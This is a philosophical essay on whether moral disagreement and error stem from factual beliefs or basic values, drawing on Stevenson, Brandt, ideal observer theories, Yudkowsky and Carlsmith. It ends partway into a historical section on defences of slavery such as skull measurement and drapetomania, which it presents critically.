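# How Much Moral Disagreement and Error Comes from Facts, and How Much from Values

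## How a moral verdict combines facts and values

Moral disagreement is a conflict between judgments about what is right, wrong, permitted or required. It is common both within and between societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating among the usual examples. Philosophers have argued since antiquity over whether such disagreement counts against the existence of moral truths. Evidence can partly answer the narrower question of how much of a disagreement comes from what people believe about the world and how much from what they care about. A false belief can also lead a whole society to permit or condemn something, so the question arises even where nobody disagrees. The answer bears on how far better knowledge would improve moral judgment.

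A moral verdict is an all-things-considered judgment that an act, practice or policy is right, wrong, permitted or required. People reach verdicts by combining factual and evaluative premises. A factual premise is a claim about how the world is, was or will be, including what other people feel and want. An evaluative premise is a claim about what matters, or how much. This division is familiar. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the British philosopher A. J. Ayer called it a "common supposition" that knowledge divides into questions of empirical fact and questions of value, though he was stating an objection he had to answer. Sorting premises this way requires no theory of what, if anything, makes the evaluative ones true.

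The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* quotes an example from the American philosopher (1908–1979) that shows how facts and values combine in a moral verdict. John's mother worries about the dangers of football and doesn't want him to play. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway. His mother might reason that football carries a real chance of serious injury, that a parent should not let a child run that chance for the sake of a game, and that it would therefore be wrong to let John play. Injury records bear directly on the claim about football, but not in the same way on the claim about parents, and the verdict depends on both. A mother who knew the risks but thought that boys should choose for themselves would let him play, and so would a very protective mother who believed that football carried almost no risk of serious injury.

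### Where a verdict can go wrong

Some mistakes are about consequences. John's mother may overestimate the chance of a concussion, or fail to foresee that John will take up motorcycles if his parents don't let him play football.

Other factual questions are about someone else's feelings and wishes, such as whether John longs to play or only wants to please his father, and how miserable a season on the sidelines would make him. These are often harder to check than injury rates. People who answer them correctly may still disagree about what is right. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Why We Disagree on Matters of Conscience* describes two people who disagree morally although both believe that gray whales are curious, intelligent and sensitive.

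A verdict can also depend on metaphysical premises, which are non-moral claims that observation cannot settle. In *Ethical Relativism*, the American philosopher Richard Brandt (1967) imagined one group that approves of children killing their parents when the parents reach a certain age, and another that strongly condemns it. The first group may think the killing is necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife. Both groups could then accept the same principle, that a child should treat a parent in whatever way the parent's long-run welfare requires. Brandt rightly concluded that even a shocking difference in verdicts need not be a difference in values. He also suggested that agreement about the facts might remove the dispute, but nobody knows how to bring about agreement on the afterlife.

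If John and his mother agree about the risks and about how much he wants to play, their disagreement comes from their basic values. She gives more weight to his safety than he does, and less to the game.

Self-interest and bias differ from the rest because they influence which premises a person accepts and are not premises themselves. A coach who is short of players may come to believe that the game is safer than it is, or may start to care more about letting boys make their own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may also resist a plausible moral view just because it represents them, or something they want to do, as immoral. So one person can hold a false belief about concussions through an honest mistake and another because it suits them, and only the first is likely to drop it on seeing the figures.

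### Belief and attitude

The best-known treatment of this mixture is an essay that Stevenson wrote in 1941 and later placed first in the collection *Facts and Values* (Stevenson, 1963). It distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. People disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true and at least one person is not content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other opposes or favours less, so their attitudes cannot both be satisfied, and again at least one will not leave the other's unchallenged. For example, two friends may want to dine together but prefer different restaurants.

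Disagreement *about* attitudes is a disagreement in belief, though it is easy to confuse with disagreement *in* attitude. For example, if one person thinks that most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks that they won't, they disagree about what voters' attitudes will be, and a poll could settle the dispute.

Most moral arguments contain both disagreement in attitude and disagreement in belief. Stevenson's main example is a wage dispute. The union holds that the workers ought to get more and the company holds that they ought not, so they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief, about how far the cost of living has risen or what the company could pay and still make a profit. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* uses two medical researchers to show that each kind can occur alone. If both want to cure a disease but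 dispute whether a treatment works, they disagree only in belief. If they agree on what each of two treatments would do but dispute which disease should get the limited money, they disagree only in attitude.

Stevenson thought that attitudes play the main role in moral disagreement. The wage argument ends if the company accepts the higher wage while still disputing the cost of living, but it continues if the two sides agree on every belief anyone has raised and still want different wages. Yet attitudes often depend on beliefs: a child stops wanting to touch a live coal on coming to believe that it will burn. Stevenson declined to guess how often shared beliefs would produce shared attitudes. He held only that it is logically possible for two people to share all their beliefs, make no logical or inductive error, overlook no evidence, and still disagree because of temperament, early training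 or social position. He thought the contrary assumption, that agreement in belief will always bring agreement in attitude, was useful for encouraging inquiry but had no evidence behind it. His view was unpopular in the 1940s, and Yale denied him tenure, apparently because he had concluded that reason might be unable to settle some ethical disputes.

Stevenson also drew a stronger, contested conclusion, that a moral judgment consists at least partly in an attitude. In *A Normative Theory of Disagreement*, Bex-Priestley and Shemmer describe the long-standing worry that if moral judgments are more like desires than beliefs, it is puzzling why a clash between them should count as disagreement. Stevenson's distinction between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude does not depend on his stronger conclusion, because a philosopher who thinks moral judgments are beliefs that are true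 or false can still accept that moral disputes usually come with clashing desires and often grow out of conflicting beliefs about non-moral matters.

The term "attitude" is too broad for tracing errors. The company's representative may oppose the raise because he thinks it unfair to shareholders, or because his bonus depends on the wage bill. Stevenson counts both motives as attitudes, but only the view about shareholders is a value that the representative could offer the union as a reason.

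### The test for basic disagreement

A moral disagreement is basic if it would remain once both sides had the same true non-moral beliefs and reasoned without mistakes. Philosophers use several names for this. Brandt calls a disagreement "fundamental" if perfect agreement about the properties of the thing being evaluated would not remove it. Caven's doctoral thesis, *Moral Disagreement* (2015), adds that the two people must be in the same context. This is sensible, because a parent may forbid tackling for a son of seven while another allows it for a son of seventeen, and the two need not disagree about anything.

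Caven also points out that a fundamental disagreement need not be permanent. People's weightings change over a lifetime, so two opponents may move closer together without learning any new facts. Conversely, a dispute over the remote consequences of a policy may never end and still be about facts. An observer can therefore infer little about the source of a disagreement from how long it lasts.

It is hard to decide what counts as a mistake. Ignorance of the facts and faulty logic clearly do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have also proposed prejudice, lack of imagination and too little systematic reflection. Emotion is disputed, since some regard it as a distortion and others think it helps people notice what matters. *An Alternative to Relativism* uses a stricter test, under which a disagreement is deep only if it would persist when neither party has any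 cognitive shortcoming and both know this for certain. Each item added to the list of mistakes makes basic disagreement rarer by definition. If the list is long enough, the test becomes empty, because someone can always claim that a person who still disagrees has not reflected enough. The encyclopedia concludes that confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive are premature until philosophers settle what belongs on the list.

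A narrow version, which requires only shared true beliefs and valid reasoning, at least has a clear meaning, but nobody has ever been in that situation. Evidence about it therefore has to come from partial corrections, where people learn one or a few facts and an observer checks whether their verdicts change. Some philosophers go much further and imagine a judge who knows and vividly grasps everything relevant.

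### Disagreement is not the same as error

People can all be wrong about a moral question whether or not they agree. Suppose everyone in the society in Brandt's example kills their aged parents and no one objects. If there is no afterlife, or none in which an early death helps, these people are killing their parents to no purpose while following a principle that tells them to look after their parents. A survey of the society would find no disagreement about the practice, despite this error.

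An error by one's own values is a verdict that the judge's own values would reject if the judge knew the relevant facts. An outsider can accuse people of this error without claiming any moral insight that they lack, but the outsider must know the facts and what those people care about. However, Caven argues that most people are committed to several distinct values and weigh them case by case, so there may be no definite answer to what someone's values would have required if that person had been better informed.

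Saying that people's values are mistaken is different from saying that they have their facts wrong. The members of a society might know exactly how much their servants suffer and give it no weight. No new fact would change their verdict. To call them mistaken is to say that the suffering matters whether or not they think so, which requires a standard beyond their actual values. Popular approval does not supply one. Stevenson considered the proposal that "good" means what most people would approve of if they knew its nature and consequences, and replied that this definition covertly assumes democratic ideals. Brandt observed that a society's condemnation of tennis on Sundays does not, intuitively, make it wrong for a member to play.

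Someone may be in error even when a moral disagreement is basic. *An Alternative to Relativism* defends the position that a moral belief can be true for everyone even if flawless reasoners would go on disagreeing about it. Coherent reasoning also does not show that someone's values are sound. The philosopher Margit Sutrop accepts that better reasoning can help people judge similar cases alike where emotion or self-interest has made them inconsistent. But she does not expect agreement in all cases, because people rank values differently and several moral systems can each be coherent.

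### Why "how much is factual" has no single answer

It is tempting to ask for a percentage. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why there often isn't one.

Two members of a school board, A and B, must vote on a ban on tackling in school football. Both use the same rule:

support = (harms prevented × weight per harm) − 5

A and B each score the ban by multiplying the number of serious injuries they believe it would prevent in a year by the weight they give each injury, then subtracting 5 for the wrong of overriding the families' choice. They agree on the 5, and each votes for the ban if the score is positive. A believes the ban would prevent 8 injuries and gives each a weight of 1, so A's score is 8 × 1 − 5 = +3. B believes it would prevent 2 and gives each a weight of 0.5, so B's score is 2 × 0.5 − 5 = −4. The scores are 7 points apart. Suppose for now that A is right about both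 the number of injuries and their weight, and that someone tries to correct B.

| B's position | Harms prevented | Weight per harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0.5 | −4 |
| With A's facts only | 8 | 0.5 | −1 |
| With A's values only | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| With both | 8 | 1 | +3 |

Correcting B's facts first raises the score from −4 to −1. This closes 3 of the 7 points of disagreement, and correcting B's values closes the other 4. Correcting B's values first raises the score only to −3, and correcting the facts then closes the other 6 points. So the disagreement is 43 or 86 per cent factual, depending on the order of the corrections.

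The cause is the multiplication. Six more injuries add 3 points for someone who weighs each at a half and 6 points for someone who weighs each at one. Three of the seven points appear only when the belief and the weight both change, and they belong to neither alone. An analyst could split them evenly and report 4.5 points for facts and 2.5 for values, but that is a bookkeeping convention. (If verdicts were simple sums, with no interaction between beliefs and weights, the order would make no difference. Few moral questions look like that, since how much a fact matters to people depends on how much they care about what it concerns.)

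A change in the score does not always change the verdict. Neither correction alone changes B's vote, since −1 and −3 are both below zero. Someone who gave B the true injury figures and saw no change in the vote would be badly wrong to conclude that facts were irrelevant. Moral persuasion alone would not change the vote either.

Whether the disagreement is basic depends on the facts. With these weights, A supports the ban if it prevents more than 5 injuries, and B supports it if it prevents more than 10. If the true number is 8, they would still disagree with full knowledge, so the disagreement is basic even though facts may account for most of the original distance between them. If the true number is 2, A changes sides and they both vote no. If it is 12, B changes sides and they both vote yes. Their values differ by the same amount in all three cases, so finding that two people weigh harms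 differently does not show that they would disagree about the verdict if they were well informed.

The same numbers illustrate the difference between the two senses of error. If the true number is 2, A's original vote was an error by A's own values. If the true number is 8, B's belief is false, but B's vote is not an error by B's own values, because B would vote no even knowing the true number. Whether B is wrong to weigh an injury at a half is a question about values, which cannot be answered by counting injuries.

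### Where the line blurs

The calculation assumes that facts and values are separate, but ordinary moral language often mixes them. Suppose that a coach makes the boys run until they are sick. John's mother says that this is cruel, and the coach says that it is training. They may agree on exactly what happened. The word "cruel" implies something about suffering and about the attitude of the person who causes it, and it also expresses condemnation. Philosophers call words that combine description and evaluation in this way "thick".

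One way to handle the quarrel is to stop using the disputed word and see what disagreement remains. The coach may deny that he was indifferent to the boys' distress, which is a question of fact about his own mind. He may admit the indifference but think that it doesn't matter, which is a question of value. Or the two sides may only disagree about how much distress it takes before the word applies. A logic page from Lander University gives an everyday example of this last kind of disagreement, about how messy a child's room must be to count as "untidy", which a stipulated definition can settle.

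The method works less well if the word has no neutral equivalent. Battlefield surgery without anaesthetic causes terrible pain but is not usually cruel, while a joke can be cruel and cause very little. Some philosophers argue that nobody could apply the word correctly to new cases without some grasp of why its users condemn what they do. If they are right, the descriptive part of "cruel" cannot be separated from the evaluative part, and there is no clean way to give two people the same facts about cruelty without affecting their values. Others reply that the descriptive part can still be stated separately, even if the description is long and untidy. The dispute matters little where people can restate the issue in terms of injuries, wages or years of life, but it matters more where the argument depends mostly on words such as "dignity", "exploitation" or "betrayal".

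Values also help determine which facts count as relevant. In the wage dispute, the company might point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago. The union would reply that this is true but irrelevant. Stevenson explained that such information is irrelevant because it is unlikely to change anyone's present attitude. People with different values may therefore disagree about what the argument is about, even when their values don't distort their beliefs.

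In the school board example, this would mean that B gives injuries a weight of zero. B's score would then be −5 whatever the injury figures are, 8 points away from A's. Correcting B's facts first would close none of that gap, while correcting B's values first would close 2 points, and correcting the facts afterward would close the other 6. A person in B's position also has little reason to look up the injury figures, so the false belief about them may result from the person's values.

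## Philosophical accounts of a fully informed judge

Giving B the true injury figures corrects one false belief. Some philosophers go further and imagine a fully informed judge, who knows and vividly grasps every relevant non-moral fact. They hold that the correct moral judgment is the one this judge would reach. If the judge needed only information, every moral error would be a factual error. But nearly all of these philosophers also give the judge other qualities, and those qualities may bring in values.

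### The ideal observer

Adam Smith and David Hume held early versions of ideal observer theory in the eighteenth century. *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (Firth, 1951) gave it its standard modern form. On Firth's analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as by approving. Such a claim can be true even if no ideal observer exists, just as a sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet.

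Firth arrived at six conditions for the observer by looking at the reasons people give for distrusting moral judges, including themselves, and imagining someone to whom none of those reasons applied.

The observer knows all the non-moral facts, not just the morally relevant ones, because deciding which facts are morally relevant is already part of making a moral judgment. The definition excludes knowledge of moral facts for a similar reason. An observer defined as knowing what is right could not help explain what "right" means.

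The observer can also imagine all those facts vividly, which Firth called omnipercipience. A minister may know that a bombing raid will kill four hundred people without picturing the deaths. The ideal observer pictures the consequences of every possible act at once, as clearly as if they were in view. This can greatly change the observer's reaction, even though it adds little to what the observer knows.

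Disinterest, the third condition, excludes any special concern for particular people or things. The observer may care about children's health, but may not care about John's health just because he is John. An observer with no child of their own to favour can still approve of parents who favour theirs. Dispassion excludes emotions directed at particular individuals, such as jealousy of a rival, but allows general sympathy. Consistency means the observer reacts to the same act in the same way every time.

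Finally, the observer is in all other respects a normal human being. The other five conditions describe too little of the observer's mind to determine its reactions. Someone who enjoys suffering as such, no matter whose it is, could still know everything, picture it vividly, favour nobody, hate nobody and react the same way each time. Only the normality condition, the vaguest of the six, keeps such a person from being an ideal observer.

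In the case of John and his mother, the observer would know how dangerous football is and could imagine what a season on the sidelines would be like. Being disinterested, the observer would not share the coach's concern for his own team. The observer would still have to decide how much safety matters compared with a boy's freedom to choose, and the only part of the theory that bears on this is what a normal human being would feel.

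If moral judgments only reported the speaker's own feelings, two people who argued about capital punishment would not be contradicting each other. On Firth's account they do contradict each other, because both make claims about how any ideal observer would react. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends the theory on this ground. But if some ideal observers would approve of an execution and others would condemn it, both sides are wrong, because ideal observers don't all share either reaction. Brandt took this possibility seriously, since his fieldwork among the Hopi had made him doubt that informed people always agree.

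A more practical complaint is that nobody can consult an ideal observer. In *Divine Motivation Theory*, Linda Zagzebski (2004) pointed out that a person can at least try to be impartial, but it is very hard to imagine how one would react if one knew and perceived everything. This is a good objection to using the theory as a procedure but a weaker one to using it as a standard, because people can often tell which of two judges comes closer to the ideal, such as when one juror has listened to both sides and another has listened only to the prosecution.

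### Starting from a person's own desires

Other philosophers begin with what each person wants and then move to morality. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt asked which desires would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person calls the relevant available information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, and nobody tries to influence the result with praise, rewards or evaluative language. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if it would fade.

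Brandt insisted on repetition because he relied on the psychology of conditioning. Suppose a young woman dreads manual work because her parents always spoke of it with contempt. She may know that carpenters lead decent lives and still dread the work, since she acquired the feeling by association rather than inference. If she pictures real carpenters often enough and nothing bad follows, the dread may wear off, much as a fear of dogs can after many harmless meetings. So in Brandt's test, information works partly as evidence and partly as training. He accepted the awkward consequence that a desire counts as rational if it is too deeply ingrained for any facts to change it.

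Brandt moved from rational desires to right and wrong by asking which moral code fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. Their answer depends on how much they care about others after the facts have affected their desires. Brandt did not assume that knowing the facts would make everyone equally benevolent.

In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person, free of errors in reasoning, would want the actual person to want. In *Moral Realism*, from the same year, he described Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

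It matters that the informed self gives advice and doesn't just set an example. An informed Lonnie has no use for a medical handbook, but the real one should probably buy it. The philosopher Michael Smith made the same point with a case of Gary Watson's, in which a squash player has just lost and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with the racquet. A calm and rational version of him would walk over and shake hands, but he would advise the real player to keep away from his opponent.

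Lonnie's error comes almost entirely from missing information, but Railton's account of morality requires more than information. He held that the right act is roughly the one that would be rational from a social point of view, with everyone fully informed and everyone's interests counting equally. Lonnie could learn everything about dehydration, and about other people, without coming to count their interests equally with his own. Railton thought that equal counting was part of what moral talk is about, and he conceded that someone might know what was right and have no reason to do it.

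David Lewis took a narrower view of the information that counts. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes the craving would go away desires the drug without valuing it. Imaginative acquaintance with something is knowing what it would be like. A person may admire the idea of a life free of loyalty and love without knowing how living that way would feel, and that admiration is weak evidence about whether such a life is worth having.

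Lewis did not require the judge to be disinterested or dispassionate. His theory therefore depends heavily on who "we" are, just as the ideal observer theory depends heavily on who is normal. Lewis admitted that two populations might value different things after the same acquaintance, and his theory does not imply that one of them would be mistaken.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. He also argued that the idea of such a reason implies that fully rational people would all end up with the same desires about what to do in a given situation. On his view, if they would not, there are no moral facts of the kind that people argue about.

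Smith used "fully rational" to mean having no false beliefs, having all the relevant true ones, and deliberating correctly. Correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent. For example, someone might notice a principle behind several separate sympathies and apply it to a new case. We can't expect information alone to produce convergence, because people begin with different desires, so much of the convergence would have to come from coherence. But Sutrop pointed out that several rival sets of values can each be coherent.

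The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists give special weight to disagreements among moral philosophers, because philosophers know one another's arguments and have had years to reflect. Utilitarians and Kantians still dispute what makes an act right, and egalitarians and libertarians still dispute what justice requires. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it is too early to give up on convergence, because secular moral reasoning has a short history and religious influence held it back. His argument is a fair reason for patience, but it is not evidence about whether philosophers will eventually agree.

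### Whether one mind can hold all the facts

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), questioned whether a fully informed self is possible. To compare two lives properly, the informed self must know what each is like from the inside. But the experience of some lives depends on not knowing what other lives are like. Someone who has grown up in an Amish community and never seriously considered leaving experiences that life in a way that a person with vivid memories of other lives cannot.

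One suggestion is that the informed self should live the lives one after another, but memories of the earlier lives would then affect how it experiences the later ones. Sobel also considered wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. It is hard to say how the person would then react. They might be overwhelmed, or their reaction might depend on the order in which the memories returned, and there may be no fact about which reaction is correct.

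Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), made a related objection about personality. A sociable person and a solitary one experience the same party differently, and each would need some of the other's temperament to know what the party is like for the other. No single personality includes all the traits needed to understand every experience in this way. Someone who somehow acquired them all would be a different person, and it would be unclear why that person's preferences should settle what is good for the original.

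A defender of these accounts can require less knowledge, since someone choosing between two jobs only needs to understand those two jobs. People can also learn about lives they haven't led from those who have led them. Railton's advisory version may help with differences in temperament, because an adviser can recommend a quiet evening without sharing a taste for quiet evenings. But the adviser then has to care about the person as that person actually is, and this concern is a motive, not information. These replies support the claim that learning more about one's options usually improves a choice, but not the stronger claim that one complete viewpoint determines the right answer.

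### Facts that move people for the wrong reason

Even if one mind could hold all the facts, someone would have to decide how to present them. David Velleman raised this problem in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). A person can learn the same fact from a sentence, a number, a picture or a story, and these may affect their desires differently. A surgeon can tell a patient that nine in ten people survive an operation or that one in ten dies. Both are accurate, but many patients would find the first more encouraging.

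Brandt required the information to be vivid, but one fact can be presented vividly in several ways, and somebody has to choose among them. Even if all of them are used, somebody still has to choose the order and how long to spend on each. Choosing the presentation that gives a fact the weight it should have requires an evaluative premise about how much that fact should count, and the test was supposed to work without evaluative premises.

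Allan Gibbard objects in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that a fact can change what people want without giving them any reason to change. A diner who vividly imagines what is happening inside the other guests' digestive tracts may lose all wish to eat with them. The diner has the facts right, but hardly anyone would conclude that there had been something wrong with wanting to go to dinner parties.

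Brandt could answer that the disgust would wear off with repetition, as it seems to for many medical students, and that is probably true of most people. But if a diner's disgust never wore off, Brandt would have to say that the diner's wish for company at dinner was irrational all along.

The same difficulty arises in real moral disputes. Suppose a film of a slaughterhouse puts someone off meat. A vegetarian may say that the viewer has finally understood what meat-eating involves, while a farmer may say that the viewer is squeamish. They can agree about everything in the film and about its effect on the viewer's appetite. To decide who is right, they must judge whether the revulsion is a fitting response to what happens to the animals, and they cannot learn that from the film.

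In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked more generally why an ideal observer's reactions should be trusted. People who want to know the time trust someone with a good clock because that person is likely to be right. A philosopher who thinks there is no moral truth apart from the ideal observer's reactions cannot give this kind of reason for trusting the observer. Sobel, by then a defender of desire-based theories, replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that ignorant people are often not responding to the real option. Lonnie wants the milk he imagines, which would settle his stomach, and correcting his picture lets him respond to the actual milk.

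Sobel's reply justifies giving the judge more information, but not requiring the judge to be disinterested, dispassionate or normal. Critics say that these requirements assume values without saying so. Someone who believes that loyalty to one's own people is central to morality has no obvious reason to defer to an observer without loyalties. If "normal" means statistically usual, the ideal observer may enjoy public executions in a society where most people do. If it means healthy or decent, it already contains a moral judgment.

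A defender can answer, as Firth did, that the conditions come from ordinary practice. People disqualify a judge who is the defendant's brother, for example. This is a reasonable defence of impartiality as part of what most people mean by moral judgment, but it implies that the observer's authority rests partly on a shared commitment to impartiality and not just on knowledge.

### Two observers who know everything

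A small invented case shows how far information can go by itself. Two villages of equal size share a valley, and there is money for one irrigation scheme. Two observers, T and E, know exactly how well off each scheme would leave each village, including any resentment it would cause. Both score a scheme in the same way:

score = total welfare − k × gap between the villages

They differ only in k, the weight they give to equality. T cares mostly about the total and sets k at 0.1, while E cares more about equality and sets k at 0.5.

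| Scheme | Upper village | Lower village | T's score | E's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 10 | 2 | 11.2 | 8 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaky | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

T chooses the uneven scheme and E the even one, and their disagreement is basic. Neither has missed a fact, and both can picture life in the lower village at 2 and in the upper village at 10. Neither favours a village, because swapping the two would leave every score unchanged. Both are consistent and would count as normal.

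Michael Smith might reply that T and E haven't finished deliberating. T's rule also ranks a scheme that leaves the villages at 13 and 0, with a score of 11.7, above the uneven scheme. T may find this repugnant and raise k. E's rule ranks a scheme that leaves them at 7 and 4, with a score of 9.5, below the even one, although the upper village would gain 2 and the lower village would lose only 1. E may decide that this is too strict and lower k. Such cases could bring their values of k closer together, but nothing guarantees that they will agree.

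T and E already agree about a good deal, including that the even scheme is better than the leaky one. Each considers a change that raises the total and widens the gap an improvement if the rise in the total, divided by the rise in the gap, is greater than their value of k. They therefore agree about such changes whenever that ratio is above 0.5 or below 0.1. Moving from the even scheme to the uneven one adds 2 to the total and 8 to the gap, a ratio of 0.25, so they disagree. A theorist could remove the disagreement by declaring that only one value of k is normal, but that would settle the moral question by definition.

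### Acting only where informed wishes agree

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to plan for such disagreements when asking what a superintelligent AI should aim at. He didn't trust any group of programmers to write down the right values, so he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and start from the wishes that cohere.

In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but hardly helps him. Knowing more is the first of the better conditions. The second is thinking faster, which might lead a person to a simpler way of getting what they already want.

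The third condition is that we are more like the people we wish we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of what Fred would want on reflection. Better self-knowledge helps reach that result, but the procedure also has to give Fred's wish to be better priority over his hatred. The fourth condition, having "grown up farther together", adds the influence that people would have on one another.

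Yudkowsky distinguished three ways a person's extrapolated wishes could be unclear. "Spread" is unpredictability in what the person would come to want, "muddle" is inconsistency in it, and "distance" is how hard the result would be to explain to the person as they are now. He proposed that the AI should leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, and should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent, so coherence is not a majority vote. Later in the paper he decided that these rules about agreement might not belong in the starting design.

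He didn't claim the result would necessarily be good. If 80 per cent of people remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and he called this "a real possibility". He refused to rule it out with a list of rights, because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. He suggested that a human judge with the power to switch the system off might inspect the outcome first. He wrote that the extrapolated will of humanity would have no moral authority, and that he would not be obliged to change his mind if it differed from his own view.

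### Which idealisation has authority

*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the general view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. Part of the view's appeal comes from cases like Fred's boxes. In Carlsmith's own example, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Learning this would correct Alfred's mistake by his own standards. Harriet, by contrast, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this, and no fact settles which of the two desires should take priority.

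Carlsmith thinks that human values are too tangled for an idealiser to add knowledge while holding a person's goals constant, as would be possible if each person had one fixed goal. The idealising process has to resolve the tangle, so the choice of process partly determines what the person's values turn out to be.

Full information would also require an enormously enlarged mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who would rather fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny machines than with happy puppies. The enlarged self says that the patterns are something like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he can't explain their appeal to an ordinary human. Carlsmith would agree with him if he were enlarged the same way, but he would also agree with his brainwashed self if someone brainwashed him. A less exotic case is a novel that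 contains no falsehoods and reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel has to decide whether reading it would educate or corrupt them.

One way to choose a process is to look for one that is best regardless of the person's attitudes. Full information is the strongest candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. But the order in which a person learns things may affect the attitudes they end up with, and they must still settle conflicts like Harriet's.

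Another way to idealise a person is to use the process they actually favour. But people can be conflicted about how to reflect, and they may favour a process that keeps them from learning the truth. Using the process they would favour if idealised is circular without a separate account of how to idealise them. Nor is it enough that a person would approve of the process after going through it. A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it led to more paperclips.

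Carlsmith allows that many processes might converge, at least in part. He doubts that any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can treat those as mistakes even if his idealised selves disagree about much else. He treats idealised selves as advisers whom a person may trust to different degrees. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. In doing so, the friend would not be trying to match any further standard, and Carlsmith admits that he has not worked out how the choice could then avoid being arbitrary.

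## The historical record on slavery and the subordination of women

People in the past sometimes learned that a belief behind a moral verdict was false, and slavery and the subordination of women are among the best-documented cases. Defenders of both made claims about what enslaved people and women were like, and critics checked some of those claims while the practices still existed. If a verdict depended on such a claim, refuting the claim should have changed the verdict. Who gained from the claim also matters, because people are slower to give up a belief that benefits them.

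### Natural slaves and measured skulls

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He claimed that they can follow another person's reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, so they are better off with a master. He knew that some Greeks thought slavery rested only on convention and force, and he admitted that natural slaves often had the bodies of free men. Athens provided contrary evidence, since slaves ran workshops there and the banker Pasion, a former slave, had become rich and a citizen.

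Aristotle held that it is unjust to enslave someone who is not a slave by nature, meaning someone who lacks the ability to deliberate. Most slaves in Greece were war captives, foreigners bought by traders, or the children of slaves, and nobody tested whether they had this ability. If no one is a slave by nature, his principle implies that nearly all the slavery he saw was unjust, so his acceptance of it looks like an error by his own values. But he may not have relied heavily on the theory, since he also advised masters to promise slaves their freedom as a reward, which is hard to reconcile with the view that slavery is good for them.

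Most Greeks may not have needed the theory of natural slavery to accept the practice. In *Shame and Necessity* (1993), Bernard Williams argued that they usually saw enslavement as a terrible misfortune and slavery as necessary to their way of life. Someone with that view could have acknowledged every fact about slaves' abilities and still accepted slavery.

Aristotle's argument also has an evaluative premise, that people who cannot plan may be owned. Such a person may need a guardian, but a guardian may not sell his ward. Thomas Jefferson similarly wrote in an 1809 letter that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him the owner of other people, though Jefferson continued to own slaves.

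Nineteenth-century racial scientists tried to support the factual premise with measurements. Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, measured the volume of skulls by filling them with seed and later with lead shot. In *Crania Americana* (1839) he reported an average of 87 cubic inches for "Caucasian" skulls and 78 for "Ethiopian" ones, and defenders of slavery welcomed his work. In 1978 Stephen Jay Gould accused him of unconsciously skewing the figures. Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured almost half of the skulls in 2011 and found that Morton had made few errors and that these did not systematically favour his views.

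However, skull volume doesn't measure intelligence, so more accurate measurements alone would not have settled the dispute between Morton and the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann. Tiedemann had made similar measurements in the 1830s. Morton compared averages, but Tiedemann noticed how much the ranges overlapped and concluded that Africans were the intellectual equals of Europeans.

Another factual question was what enslaved people wanted. Thousands of them ran away, and the obvious explanation was that they did not want to be slaves. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a Southern physician, proposed instead that they had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania. According to the Library of Virginia's *Slavery, Madness and the 1840 Census* (2020), he blamed it on lenient masters who let enslaved people believe that the races might be equal. A doctor who counts running away as a symptom will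 not accept any number of escapes as evidence that people object to slavery. Cartwright also described a disease that supposedly dulled Black people's skin to pain. Northerners and medical experts mocked him, but his ideas were popular in the South.

### The census of 1840

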